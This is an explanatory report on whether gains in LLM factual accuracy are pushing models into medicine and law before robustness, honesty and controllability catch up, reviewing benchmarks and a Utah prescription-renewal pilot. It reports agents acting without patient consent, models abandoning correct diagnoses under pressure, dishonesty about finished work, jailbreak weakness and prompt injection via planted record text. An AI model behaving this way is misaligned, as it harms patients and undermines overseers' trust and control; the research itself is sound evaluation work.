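# Factual reliability and the pace of AI deployment in high-stakes domains

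## What is being asked, and what would count as a yes?

Large language models are programs that learn patterns from large collections of text and use them to answer questions, draft documents and, increasingly, carry out tasks through other software. Their best-known fault is hallucination, which means presenting a false or unsupported statement as fact. Models hallucinate far less than they did in 2024. Over the same period, they have spread into high-stakes domains, which are fields such as medicine, law and infrastructure where one error can kill someone, take away a person's liberty, lose a large sum of money or shut down a public service.

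Improving factual reliability may speed up AI deployment in high-stakes domains. If wrong answers have kept hospitals and courts from using language models, they may adopt more accurate models that still have other weaknesses. A model that rarely states falsehoods may still be easy to trick, quick to give way to a confident user, or hard to keep within its instructions. This concern is part of a wider idea called differential progress, which holds that the order in which technologies and safeguards arrive matters and that people can influence it.

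### One assistant, four properties

Suppose a hospital installs an assistant that runs on a language model. It reads patients' files, answers doctors' questions about drugs and can prepare orders for the pharmacy.

A model's factual reliability is how seldom it states something false as true. It can avoid false statements by answering correctly or by declining to answer when it would otherwise have to guess, which researchers call abstention. Accuracy, by contrast, is the share of questions it answers correctly. An assistant that answers 80 of 100 dosing questions correctly and abstains on the rest is 80% accurate and makes no false statements. One that answers 90 correctly and guesses wrong on the other ten is more accurate but less reliable. Most published tests report accuracy, so it often has to stand in for factual reliability, which can be misleading.

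Robustness means keeping performance and safe behaviour when inputs are reworded, unusual, faulty or hostile. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures part of this in agents, which are models that act through other software. It runs the same tasks under normal conditions and again with paraphrased instructions, rearranged data or failing tools, then divides the second success rate by the first, capping the result at 1. An agent that completes 80% of its tasks normally and 60% after rewording scores 0.75. The measure excludes deliberate attacks, but a hospital has to account for them. *The Model Knows Better* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) found that text planted in a patient's record can change medical decisions that models otherwise get right.

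Honesty under pressure means saying what the model believes to be true even when a user, an instruction or a goal pushes the other way. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures this separately from accuracy. It uses neutral questions to establish what the model believes and a second prompt to give the model a reason to misstate that belief. The model is accurate if its belief matches the truth and honest if its statement matches its belief, so it can be either one without the other.

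In a hospital, the pressure might come from a doctor who is wrong. In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user contradict five models after they had answered medical questions correctly. The models dropped the correct answer in 7.0% of these exchanges, and the odds were 2.6 times as high when the user claimed to be a physician as when the user was a layperson. One of the five, GPT-OSS-120B, gave way in fewer than 1% of cases, so the fault is not inherent in the technology. Giving way is also not always dishonest, because a physician's word is some evidence and the model may have revised its estimate. For this reason, Ren and colleagues excluded prompts that claim new evidence from their test.

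Controllability is how far people can see what a system is doing, keep it within its authorised scope, correct it and stop it. It matters most once a system takes actions. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability and governability to the properties that need checking in systems that act on their surroundings or retain memory. Recoverability is roughly whether people can repair what has gone wrong, and governability is roughly whether they remain in charge.

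An agent can achieve the required outcomes and still break procedural rules along the way. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested 14 models on 47 simulated cases, running each model through each case three times. The cases were based on the real work of patient advocates, who help people obtain care that a clinician has recommended. Of the 921 runs that reached every required outcome, 254 (28%) broke a procedural rule. The agent lacked a permission it needed in 164 of those runs; across the benchmark, the missing permission was usually the patient's consent. Claude Opus 5 reached all the outcomes in 81.6% of its runs and did so by a valid route in 52.5%. Similarly, the hospital assistant could arrange the right walking frame from the right supplier but release the patient's records without asking.

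The properties overlap. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Liang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared several set-ups of one small model on questions about Australian tenancy law. Two set-ups had the same accuracy, 83.7%, but serious failures occurred in 11.7% of answers from one and 8.0% from the other. These failures include invented citations and unsupported deadlines, which are hallucinations by any ordinary definition, so the result does not prove that accuracy and safety are separate. The comparison establishes most firmly that a score for correct answers can miss false statements made along the way.

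### Assisted and autonomous use

In assisted use, a person approves each output before it takes effect, while in autonomous use the output takes effect without approval. The hospital assistant is in assisted use when a doctor must sign the orders it drafts, and in autonomous use when its orders go straight to the pharmacy. The model may be identical in both. In an example from Rabanser and colleagues, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the other 10% may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

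Labels do not always match this distinction. *CPT Appendix S*, the American Medical Association's guide to describing AI in its codes for medical services, sorts software into assistive, augmentative and autonomous, and divides the last category into three levels. Level I software recommends a diagnosis or treatment that a clinician must accept or reject, so it counts as assisted use even though it is labelled autonomous. Level II software gives the clinician a reasonable chance to cancel an action before it happens, but goes ahead if the clinician does nothing. Level III software begins managing the patient and continues unless a clinician intervenes.

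A pilot in Utah is designed to move a single AI product from physician review to renewing some prescriptions without it. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the company Doctronic may use AI to renew existing prescriptions, except for controlled substances. The company's proposal has a physician review the prescriptions of the first 250 patients before they reach a pharmacy. After that, the software would send renewals it classifies as appropriate directly to the pharmacy, and difficult cases to a physician. About three months after launch, autonomous renewal was still only planned, and a licensed practitioner had to authorise every request, according to the Office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

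### The four links

The claim that factual reliability brings models into high-stakes work too early breaks into four parts.

1. Factual reliability has improved.
2. Factual error was the binding constraint on some use, meaning the obstacle whose removal would by itself change whether people use a system.
3. That use then expanded.
4. Robustness, honesty under pressure or controllability is not yet adequate for that use.

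A yes requires all four links to hold for the same use. Showing that accuracy opened the way to assisted note-taking and that models are too easy to trick for autonomous prescribing would not be enough, because those are different uses. Someone who thinks each link is 80% likely, given the ones before it, should put the whole chain at only about 41%.

Binding constraints are hard to identify because obstacles occur together. Utah had to relax certain professional and telehealth rules before Doctronic could start. If the software had also been too inaccurate, neither better software nor looser rules would have been enough alone, and neither obstacle would have been binding until the other was removed. Accuracy can also affect the rules, since good test results may persuade an official to grant an exemption. In that case, the accuracy gain would have enabled the deployment indirectly.

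Adequacy raises a different difficulty because it depends on the whole system and its setting, not just the model. In Utah, an outside team tested the Doctronic system by attacking it and reported potential vulnerabilities under adversarial use. The state office concluded that the pilot's guardrails substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users, and pointed to hard stops that prevent unauthorised dispensing of controlled substances. A model that is easy to trick may be acceptable if the surrounding software leaves little to gain from tricking it.

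The severity of failures matters as well as their frequency. Rabanser and colleagues score safety as 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its expected severity, where the most severe violation counts as 1. They leave this score out of their overall average because averaging would hide a rare disaster. The safety score can also hide one. An agent that breaks a rule in 1% of tasks with severity 1 scores 0.99, and so does an agent that breaks a rule in 4% of tasks with severity 0.25. A hospital would have good reason to prefer the second agent because its violations are less severe.

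### Three answers

Some people think that greater accuracy leads to AI being deployed too early, because buyers can easily recognise and count errors such as a wrong dose, while a weakness to hidden instructions shows only when someone exploits it. Ren and colleagues use the word "safetywashing" for presenting better capabilities as evidence of safer behaviour. In their 2025 tests, models built with more computing power were more accurate and, if anything, less honest under pressure. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Beliefs Collapse*, found an extreme case in the older model GPT-4o, which dropped 96% of its initially correct diagnoses after a simulated chief of medicine contradicted it over three rounds. People may also take more risks with a tool because it has become safer, an effect known as risk compensation. In a letter raising a related concern, the American College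 of Physicians (2026) urged Utah's medical licensing board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. The letter shows that clinicians are worried, but it isn't evidence of harm.

The opposite answer is that accuracy is safety, and that the rest improves with it. Wrong doses harm patients whatever else is true of the software. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, tested 34 models on 200 radiology questions, first alone and then with a clinician's short explanation supporting the right answer. Accuracy rose from 73.5% to 94.1%, and errors that could plausibly cause serious clinical harm fell from 12.0% to 2.6% of answers. These figures lend this view some support, despite the paper's title, because dangerous errors fell roughly in proportion to all errors, making up about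 45% of wrong answers before and 44% after. However, the explanations were written by someone who knew the answers, and no hospital can supply such explanations. When the models instead received automated search results, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the rate of confident, dangerous errors stayed at 8.0%.

Another argument, which Rabanser and colleagues consider as an objection to their own work, is that a model that always succeeds is trivially consistent, so enough capability makes separate tests of reliability redundant. They accept this for perfect models but reply that current ones are far from perfect. Their results partly support the objection, because recent models broke fewer rules and judged their own chances of success better than earlier ones. Xiao and colleagues also found two models, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek-R1, that diagnosed well and held firm. The argument is weakest on controllability,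 because an assistant can be right in everything it says and still act without permission.

A third group holds that accuracy matters little because other obstacles set the pace of deployment, such as licensing, liability, payment, old computer systems, and staff who do not want the software. In *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026), an interview study of agents in healthcare, one participant said "we don't like autonomy here", and others described tight limits even on paperwork. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) put the deployment of agents in single digits across nearly all business functions, while capabilities were rising fast. We would expect this pattern if the third group were right, but also if agents were still too error-prone, and on one test of ordinary computer tasks they failed about one attempt in three.

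### Why the trend cannot settle it

Between 2023 and 2026, models became more accurate and more people used them, but nearly everything else in the industry rose too. Stanford HAI reports that global corporate investment in AI more than doubled in 2025, that 88% of organisations had adopted AI, and that scores on a leading programming test went from 60% to nearly 100% of the human baseline in a single year. Any two measures that rose over this period will correlate. Accuracy and adoption would rise together whether accuracy drove adoption, investment drove both, or adoption funded the research that improved accuracy.

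Use that began before accuracy was good is more informative, because it shows that errors were not preventing that use. It is weaker evidence about riskier uses, so the comparison has to keep the kind of use fixed. For example, a doctor who consulted an unreliable chatbot in 2024 and checked the answer, which is assisted use, might have refused to let the chatbot send an order.

If use begins just after an accuracy gain, that suggests the gain contributed to adoption. But the timing can mislead, because a new model usually also brings changes in price, speed and the ability to operate other software, and a hospital may adopt it for any of these. The clearest evidence would come from a case in which only factual reliability changed, for instance because an organisation kept its model and gave it a better reference library. Liang and colleagues kept the model constant while adding safeguards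 one at a time, but they measured the system's answers, not whether anyone then used it more.

Officials come closest to stating a motive when they cite accuracy as the reason for an approval. Doctronic's proposal to Utah cites a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which the system's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, with no clinical hallucinations. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), a trade publication, reports that the data impressed the state's Department of Commerce. But Doctronic was arguing for its own approval, and Utah said in the agreement that it was granting regulatory relief, not an endorsement. The terms also cover identity checks, data security, a fixed list of drugs and the logging of every decision, so officials considered more than accuracy. Not every official body agreed. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*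 (2026) answers a letter signed by 11 of the medical licensing board's 14 members.

Finally, sectors where accuracy rose but use did not would be strong evidence that other obstacles set the pace. But it is hard to know whether accuracy rose on the work those sectors do. Stanford HAI describes a review of more than 500 studies of clinical AI in which nearly half relied on exam-style questions and only 5% used real clinical data. A hospital that doesn't respond to a higher exam score may face another obstacle, or it may doubt that the score reflects how well the AI would work for its patients.

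## How far has factual reliability come?

Factual reliability is the easiest of the four links to test, because several organisations count models' false answers. Their counts show a large improvement since late 2025, though its size depends on the task and on how a model responds to questions it can't answer correctly.

### Why models state falsehoods

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. It learns facts that recur thousands of times, such as the capital of France, much better than rare ones. The date of a minor court ruling may appear once in the collection or not at all, and the model cannot infer it from a general pattern. But the model has seen many similar questions followed by a date, so it produces a plausible one.

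Developers then tune the model with tests and feedback, which could teach it to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue that this stage often teaches the model to guess instead, because most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) built a test around this argument in *AA-Omniscience*.

Suppose a right answer earns one point and a model's best guess has a probability q of being right. If wrong answers lose no points, guessing earns q points on average and abstaining earns none, so the model always has an incentive to guess. If a wrong answer loses k points, guessing earns q − k(1 − q) on average, which is positive only when q is greater than k/(1 + k). The model should therefore answer only when it is more than 50% sure if the penalty is one point, and more than 90% sure if the penalty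 is nine. A hospital asking about drug doses would want a threshold of at least 90%.

This argument applies to errors about facts that a model lacks, but it explains less about why a model misreports a document it has just received, since the document contains the right answer.

### What reduces false statements

One remedy is to teach models more facts, so that they have to guess less often. Among open-weight models, whose developers publish the underlying numbers, larger ones tend to know more, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI systems. Larger models are not always more cautious, though. When the company launched its benchmark, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored better overall than larger versions of Kimi K2 because it guessed less.

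Retrieval supplies the model with text from a search engine or a reference library, so it can look up what it hasn't learned. But the model needs some knowledge of the subject to search for the right thing. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) gives the example of a question about MCP, a standard for connecting models to other software. A model that misreads the abbreviation as "Multi Client Persistence" will search for the wrong thing. Retrieval also doesn't stop a model from giving wrong answers confidently, as the radiology tests by Wind and colleagues showed.

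Reasoning, in which a model works through intermediate steps before it answers, helps when the steps can expose a mistake. In an example from OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), a model checking a user's algebra first approves the solution x = 3, then puts 3 back into the equation, finds that the two sides differ and traces the error to an earlier line. A model cannot check a half-remembered date this way. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which tests recall of facts, Claude Fable 5.2 answered 77% of questions correctly at high reasoning effort and 79% at maximum effort.

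Finally, developers can train a model to abstain when it is unsure. This can reduce false statements without adding any knowledge, but it leaves more questions unanswered, and a model that abstained on every question would be useless even though it was never wrong.

### How AA-Omniscience counts errors

AA-Omniscience is the most useful public measure of factual reliability because it counts wrong answers and abstentions separately. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including health and law. An AI agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and Jackson and colleagues filtered them to keep the set hard for leading models. The models get no search tools or documents and are told to answer only if they are confident.

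Another model grades each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heat content of a type of coke, in millions of British thermal units per ton. The correct answer is 24.8, so 25 is partly correct and 28.0 is incorrect. Besides accuracy, the grades yield two measures:

- The hallucination rate is the share of questions *not* answered correctly on which the model gave a wrong answer. The rest are abstentions and partly correct answers.
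- The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so it runs from −100 to 100.

The hallucination rate is the number of false answers as a share of the questions that a model did not get right. Gemini 3 Flash's rate of 91% therefore did not mean that 91% of all its answers were false, as TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* explains. The model got about 54% of questions right, so roughly 42% of its responses were false (91% of the remaining 46%).

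Suppose a cautious model has an accuracy of 48.3% and a hallucination rate of 4.3%. It gives false answers to 4.3% of the remaining 51.7% of questions, or 2.2% of all questions. A more knowledgeable model with an accuracy of 68.4% and a hallucination rate of 70% gives false answers to 70% of the remaining 31.6%, or 22.1% of all questions. The second model gives ten times as many false answers, yet both have a net score (the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of false ones) of 46.

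The two models tie because the net score lets one false answer cancel one correct answer. A hospital might consider a false answer ten times as bad as a correct one is good. With that penalty, the cautious model scores 26 and the knowledgeable one scores −153. The benchmark's ranking therefore suits users for whom errors do little harm better than it suits most high-stakes work.

Jackson and colleagues selected questions that leading models find hard, so a false share of 22% does not mean that 22% of a model's everyday answers are false. The test is better for comparing models than for predicting error rates in a clinic. It also runs each question only once, so it does not show whether a model would repeat its answer.

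### From November 2025 to autumn 2026

When Jackson and colleagues launched their benchmark in November 2025, only three of the 36 models tested gave more correct answers than incorrect ones. Claude 4.1 Opus led with a net score of 4.8. A model that abstained from every question would have scored 0 and come fourth. GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but it gave false answers to 81% of the remaining questions (its hallucination rate), or about half of all questions.

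Newer models were not always more careful at that point. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, had a hallucination rate of 51%, well below GPT-5's. Developers spent the next year or so making models more knowledgeable, but some of the most knowledgeable still guessed at almost everything.

Google's next two models show how much abstention can reduce false responses. Gemini 3 Pro raised the top net score to 13, mainly by answering more questions correctly, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. About 40% of its responses were still false. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was no more accurate, scoring 55% against 56% for Gemini 3 Pro on a later Artificial Analysis leaderboard. But The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that its hallucination rate was 38 percentage points lower. The share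 of false responses fell by almost half, and the net score rose to 33.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 then took the lead, scoring 40 in June 2026 and 43 on a later leaderboard, with an accuracy of 65%. Its false share was about 22%, the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro's. It led because it abstained less and gave more correct answers, not because it made fewer false statements.

| Period | Model with the highest net score | Accuracy | Net score | False share of all responses |
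|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch, November 2025 | Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 5 | 31% |
| Soon after launch | Gemini 3 Pro | about 53% | 13 | about 40% |
| Until June 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 33 | 22% |
| From June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 65% | 43 | 22% |
| Autumn 2026 (new version) | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 67 | 12% |

The false share in the table is accuracy minus net score.

Some later models guessed more than their predecessors. Claude Opus 5 improved its net score by seven points over Opus 4.8, but its hallucination rate rose by 14 points, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 was more accurate than Fable 5 (67.2% against 65.4%), but its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. Those figures imply that the share of all questions it answered falsely rose from 22% to 24%,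 which cancelled the gain in accuracy and left the net score unchanged. Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of questions, so about one in four of its answers was false.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, also released in September, improved on both counts. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and accuracy four points higher. At one setting, the model reached a net score of 44, the highest on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard at the time. But its accuracy was at most 65%, so at least about 18% of its responses at maximum effort were false.

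Artificial Analysis replaced the question set in October 2026. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed the questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, corrected others and added new ones. It warns that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable, and most models score lower on the new one. Claude Fable 5.2 still scored 67, far above the old record of 44. Because the new set is harder, the gain is very probably real, but the 23-point difference does not measure its size.

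Fable 5.2 made fewer false statements mainly because it could answer more questions correctly. It still tended to guess when it could not. Its accuracy and net score imply that about 12% of its responses were false. Its hallucination rate, the share of false responses among the 21% of questions it did not answer correctly, was therefore above 50%, no better than the 48% of Claude 4.1 Opus at launch. A hospital that asks about rare diseases or new drugs, where the model's knowledge has the most gaps, would benefit less than the headline score suggests.

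### The most knowledgeable model guesses more

On every leaderboard since the launch, the most accurate model and the model with the lowest hallucination rate have been different. In November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 led on accuracy with 39%, while Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, 26%, but answered only 16% of questions correctly. In the spring of 2026, GPT-5.5 was the most accurate, at 57%, and Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%, according to Artificial Analysis. By September, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

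On the latest leaderboard, unlike earlier ones, the most cautious models are also highly capable. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon both have hallucination rates of 4%, meaning they guess about one time in 25 when they lack the answer, so fewer than 4% of all their responses are false. Within a year, the rate for Google's leading models fell from nearly 90% to 4%. Martindale (2026), in *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, reported that Carbon also narrowly beat Claude Opus 5.5.

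This caution leaves many questions without a full answer. Settings of Claude Fable 5.2 take the top three places on net score, the lowest of them with 64, so Gemini 4 Carbon scores 64 or less. With a hallucination rate of 4%, it can therefore answer at most about 65 out of 100 hard questions correctly. It gives at most a few false answers and leaves about a third or more of the questions without a full answer. Fable 5.2 answers 79 correctly and gets 12 wrong.

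The cautious model is generally the better choice, especially in autonomous use. In assisted use, a doctor who gets no answer can look elsewhere, but one who gets a fluent false answer has to notice the error. In autonomous use, nobody can catch the error before the output takes effect. The knowledgeable model is preferable when a user can easily check an answer, for example by running a piece of code, or when leaving a question unanswered is itself dangerous.

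### OpenAI's claim about medicine, law and finance

In May 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI tested it against its predecessor, GPT-5.3 Instant, and reported that it made 52.5% fewer false claims on high-stakes questions in fields such as medicine, law and finance, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors.

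OpenAI compared two versions of its own fast model with each other, not with a competitor's model or a professional. According to the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), OpenAI chose difficult prompts on which models were likely to hallucinate and used a language model with web access to look for factual errors in the responses. It measured both the share of claims that were wrong and the share of responses with at least one wrong claim. OpenAI cautions that the results do not represent how often ChatGPT hallucinates in ordinary use.

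It is also hard to judge the remaining danger from a relative reduction. A fall from 20% of claims to 9.5% is a reduction of 52.5%, and so is a fall from 2% to 0.95%. A clinic might accept an error rate of 0.95% and refuse one of 9.5%, but the announcement gives only the percentage change. The share of responses with any error is also more useful to a doctor than the share of false claims. If each of ten claims in a response had an independent 1% chance of being false, almost 10% of responses would contain an error.

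Other results in the system card suggest that performance in medicine improved less than the halving of false claims implies. On HealthBench, which grades health conversations against criteria written by physicians, the score rose from 49.6 to 51.4. On HealthBench Professional, which covers clinicians' work, it rose from 32.9 to 38.4. These tests measure more than truthfulness, and a model that stops inventing facts can still leave out what a doctor needs. The system card also reports weaker resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), though OpenAI calls that result "directional rather than definitive".

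OpenAI advertised the accuracy of ChatGPT's default model in medicine, law and finance, which it described as fields "where accuracy matters most". The company evidently believed that fewer false claims would make the model more attractive for such questions. That fits the idea that errors had been holding use back, but the advertising doesn't show why customers actually adopt a model. Also, most of the hundreds of millions of people who get the default model don't need a procurement committee's approval to use it.

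OpenAI's later figures are a reason to be cautious about any developer's own count. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the GPT-6 Astra announcement. The model's hallucination rate appeared first as 4.2%, then as 2%, and by the next day as 4.2% again. The figure for its predecessor moved from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model and set-up. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that the system card gave barely any details of the test, not even the number of questions.

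OpenAI's 4.2% and the 51% that Artificial Analysis measured for the same model do not necessarily contradict each other. Artificial Analysis uses hard questions without search tools and leaves correct answers out of the denominator. OpenAI has not described its test fully enough for outsiders to tell how much of the gap comes from easier prompts, access to tools or a different way of counting. Both organisations found that Astra hallucinated much less than GPT-5.6 Sol, so the improvement is more credible than either figure.

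### Is hallucination solved?

Hallucination was already rare in 2025 on some tasks that supply the facts. Vectara, a company that builds search tools, runs a leaderboard on how often models add unsupported statements when they summarise a document. In October 2025, Gemini 2.0 Flash had a rate of 0.7% and the best model 0.6%, according to The Day After AI's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Hits 0.7% Hallucination Rate*. Weeks later, even Claude 4.5 Haiku, the most cautious model in the AA-Omniscience launch results, answered about 22% of that test's questions falsely. The two tests differ in difficulty and format, but models are clearly much better at sticking to a text than at recalling obscure facts.

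A rate of 0.7% may still be too high without review. A hospital that produced 1,000 summaries a day at that rate would put an unsupported statement into about seven of them. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the statements concern and whether someone checks the summaries against the record.

Long professional documents are harder for models than short summaries. GDP.pdf is a benchmark with 100 tasks based on 4,592 pages, and a response passes only if it meets every criterion for its task. GPT-6 Astra passed in 31% of attempts, the best result in September 2026. A model can meet most criteria and still fail most tasks, because each task has about 13 criteria on average. If a model met each one independently 91% of the time, it would pass about 31% of tasks. The criteria cover omissions and poor analysis as well as false statements. But a lawyer or an engineer who needs every part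 of an answer to be right would still have to check most of the work.

Artificial Analysis now separates these faults when it scores legal work. In its version of a benchmark from Harvey, a legal AI company, a document gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other criterion.

Google's factuality benchmark also shows why a single score is not enough to measure factual reliability. It tests four abilities separately: staying faithful to a document, recalling facts, using web search and describing images. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reported that Gemini 3 Pro had the best overall accuracy at the time, 68.8%, and that access to search helped. A hospital assistant may need all four abilities in one conversation, for instance to read a scan, find a guideline, recall a drug's side effects and summarise the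 patient's notes.

Medical questions remain difficult even for models that do well on general tests. The best models of late 2026 are probably better than the average of the 34 that Wind and colleagues tested on radiology, but they still fall well short on clinicians' work. Forlini reports that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 58.1% on HealthBench Professional. Four months earlier, OpenAI reported 38.4 for GPT-5.5 Instant, although that model comes from a different developer and is much cheaper to run. Both scores leave much room for improvement, though neither is an error rate.

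The problem of factual reliability is therefore close to solved for summarising a supplied text when a person reviews the result. It is also close to solved for factual questions put to the most cautious models, if the user can accept many unanswered ones. It is not solved for long documents, open-ended medical advice, or hard questions that a model must answer from memory, to which the most knowledgeable model still gives a false answer about one time in eight. A model that declines to answer avoids making a false statement, but it gives little help to an emergency doctor who needs an answer within a minute.

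## Have robustness, honesty under pressure and controllability kept pace?

Progress on robustness, honesty under pressure and controllability is harder to measure than progress on false answers, because few organisations have run the same test on successive generations of models. The available results show that models improved greatly in 2026 on faults that developers specifically trained them to avoid, such as obeying instructions hidden in a web page. Agents have improved much less at getting the same result each time they attempt a task. In at least one release, factual accuracy rose while honesty about finished work got worse.

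### What rose with capability in 2024

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether safety improves by itself as models become more capable, as some people expect. They collected 26 chat models' scores on twelve ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, and rescaled every test to the same average and spread. Then they used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the twelve scores that varied most across the models. This sum served as each model's capability score, and it captured about 71% of the variation in the original results.

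Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by score on each safety test, where a higher score always meant safer behaviour, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. Identical rankings have a correlation of 100%, unrelated ones about 0, and reversed ones −100%. For comparison, maths scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%.

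| What the test measured | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognising ethical and unethical conduct | 82.2% |
| Understanding sentences chosen to fool older models | 81.5% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Resisting jailbreaks (three tests) | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Avoiding harmful conduct in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |

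More capable models knew more about facts and moral norms, but they also agreed with users more often and were somewhat easier to jailbreak. They handled tricky sentences better but deliberate attacks worse, so robustness to one did not imply robustness to the other.

Whether calibration appears to have kept pace could also depend on how it is measured. A calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it states 70% confidence. The Brier score, a popular measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with only 20.1% for calibration error alone. This is because the Brier score adds a second term to calibration error, c(1 − c), where c is the share of questions the model gets right at a given level of confidence. The term is 0.25 at 50% accuracy and about 0.05 at 95%. Since lower Brier scores are better, a very accurate model gets a good score even if its stated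 confidence means little.

These figures are dated, since the models in the study included Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, which current models far surpass. Ren and colleagues also compared different models at one point in time rather than following a single developer's models over time. Their more lasting contribution is the prediction that properties which rise with capability will probably improve without special effort, while the others need dedicated work.

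### Getting the same result twice

Agents provide a more recent test of that prediction. Rabanser and colleagues use twelve metrics to measure four parts of an agent's reliability: consistency, predictability, robustness and safety. Consistency is whether repeated runs of a task end the same way, follow similar steps and cost about the same. Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence indicates when it will fail.

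Two hospital agents can get the same score on an accuracy test even if one fails much more predictably than the other. Suppose each succeeds in 80% of attempts. The first always succeeds on the same 80 of 100 tasks and always fails on the other 20, so the hospital can learn which tasks to keep for its staff. The second has an 80% chance of success on every task, so nobody can say in advance which attempts will fail.

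The two agents get different scores for outcome consistency. In the corrected version of the metric on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a task's score is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. The first agent scores 1 on every task because its p is always 1 or 0, while the second scores 0.36. The formula in the original preprint gave 0 to any task with both successful and failed runs, so an agent that failed once in ten runs scored the same as one that failed in half of them. After the correction, the researchers found the same overall trend.

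Another metric, discrimination, is the probability that an agent reported more confidence on a randomly chosen success than on a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. An agent with good discrimination could send the cases it is least confident about to a pharmacist and handle the rest itself.

In the original tests of 14 models, accuracy rose steadily over 18 months of releases while reliability improved only modestly. That pattern has continued in the tracker, which now covers 15 agents and 24 months. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA, a set of open-ended questions that often require web browsing. They made small gains on τ-bench, which simulates customer service. The leaderboard's most accurate agent, at 80.0%, had a discrimination score of 0.54, so its confidence was almost useless for deciding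 which work to check.

More accurate agents still tend to be more reliable, with a rank correlation of about 88% across the 15 agents. The least accurate agent is also the least reliable, and the three most accurate are among the four most reliable. Part of the lag in reliability may come from the scale. Reliability scores have less room to rise, since even the worst agent scores 0.84 out of 1 on robustness. Individual models that gained accuracy without gaining reliability on the same tasks, such as GPT-5.5, are better evidence of a real lag.

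Most agents handle tool failures almost perfectly, but several lose a fifth or more of their accuracy when someone rewords the instructions. Doctors phrase the same request differently every day, so sensitivity to wording matters more to a hospital than the occasional software fault. On the customer-service tasks, the most common rule violations were wrong charges and refunds.

The tracker stops at the generation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, built from questions that some model had already got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

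The fall from about 97% to 86% means that many errors appeared on one try or wording and not on another. If each model had always failed on the same 3% of questions, its score would have stayed near 97%. Small random errors are enough to produce this fall, since a model with a 3% chance of failing on each try would get five in a row right about 86% of the time. The average error rate is still low, but a hospital could not confine the errors to a short list of known difficult questions.

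The models' weakness with images was more predictable. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with images than with text. A hospital that used these models only for written material would avoid most of the errors that Kelly and colleagues found. Their exam is new, so it shows how consistent models are now but not how quickly they have improved.

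### Resisting hidden instructions

An agent that reads emails, web pages or patient records may come across text that someone has planted to redirect it. Researchers call this prompt injection. Developers have made their clearest progress against this kind of deliberate attack, which the Princeton tests leave out.

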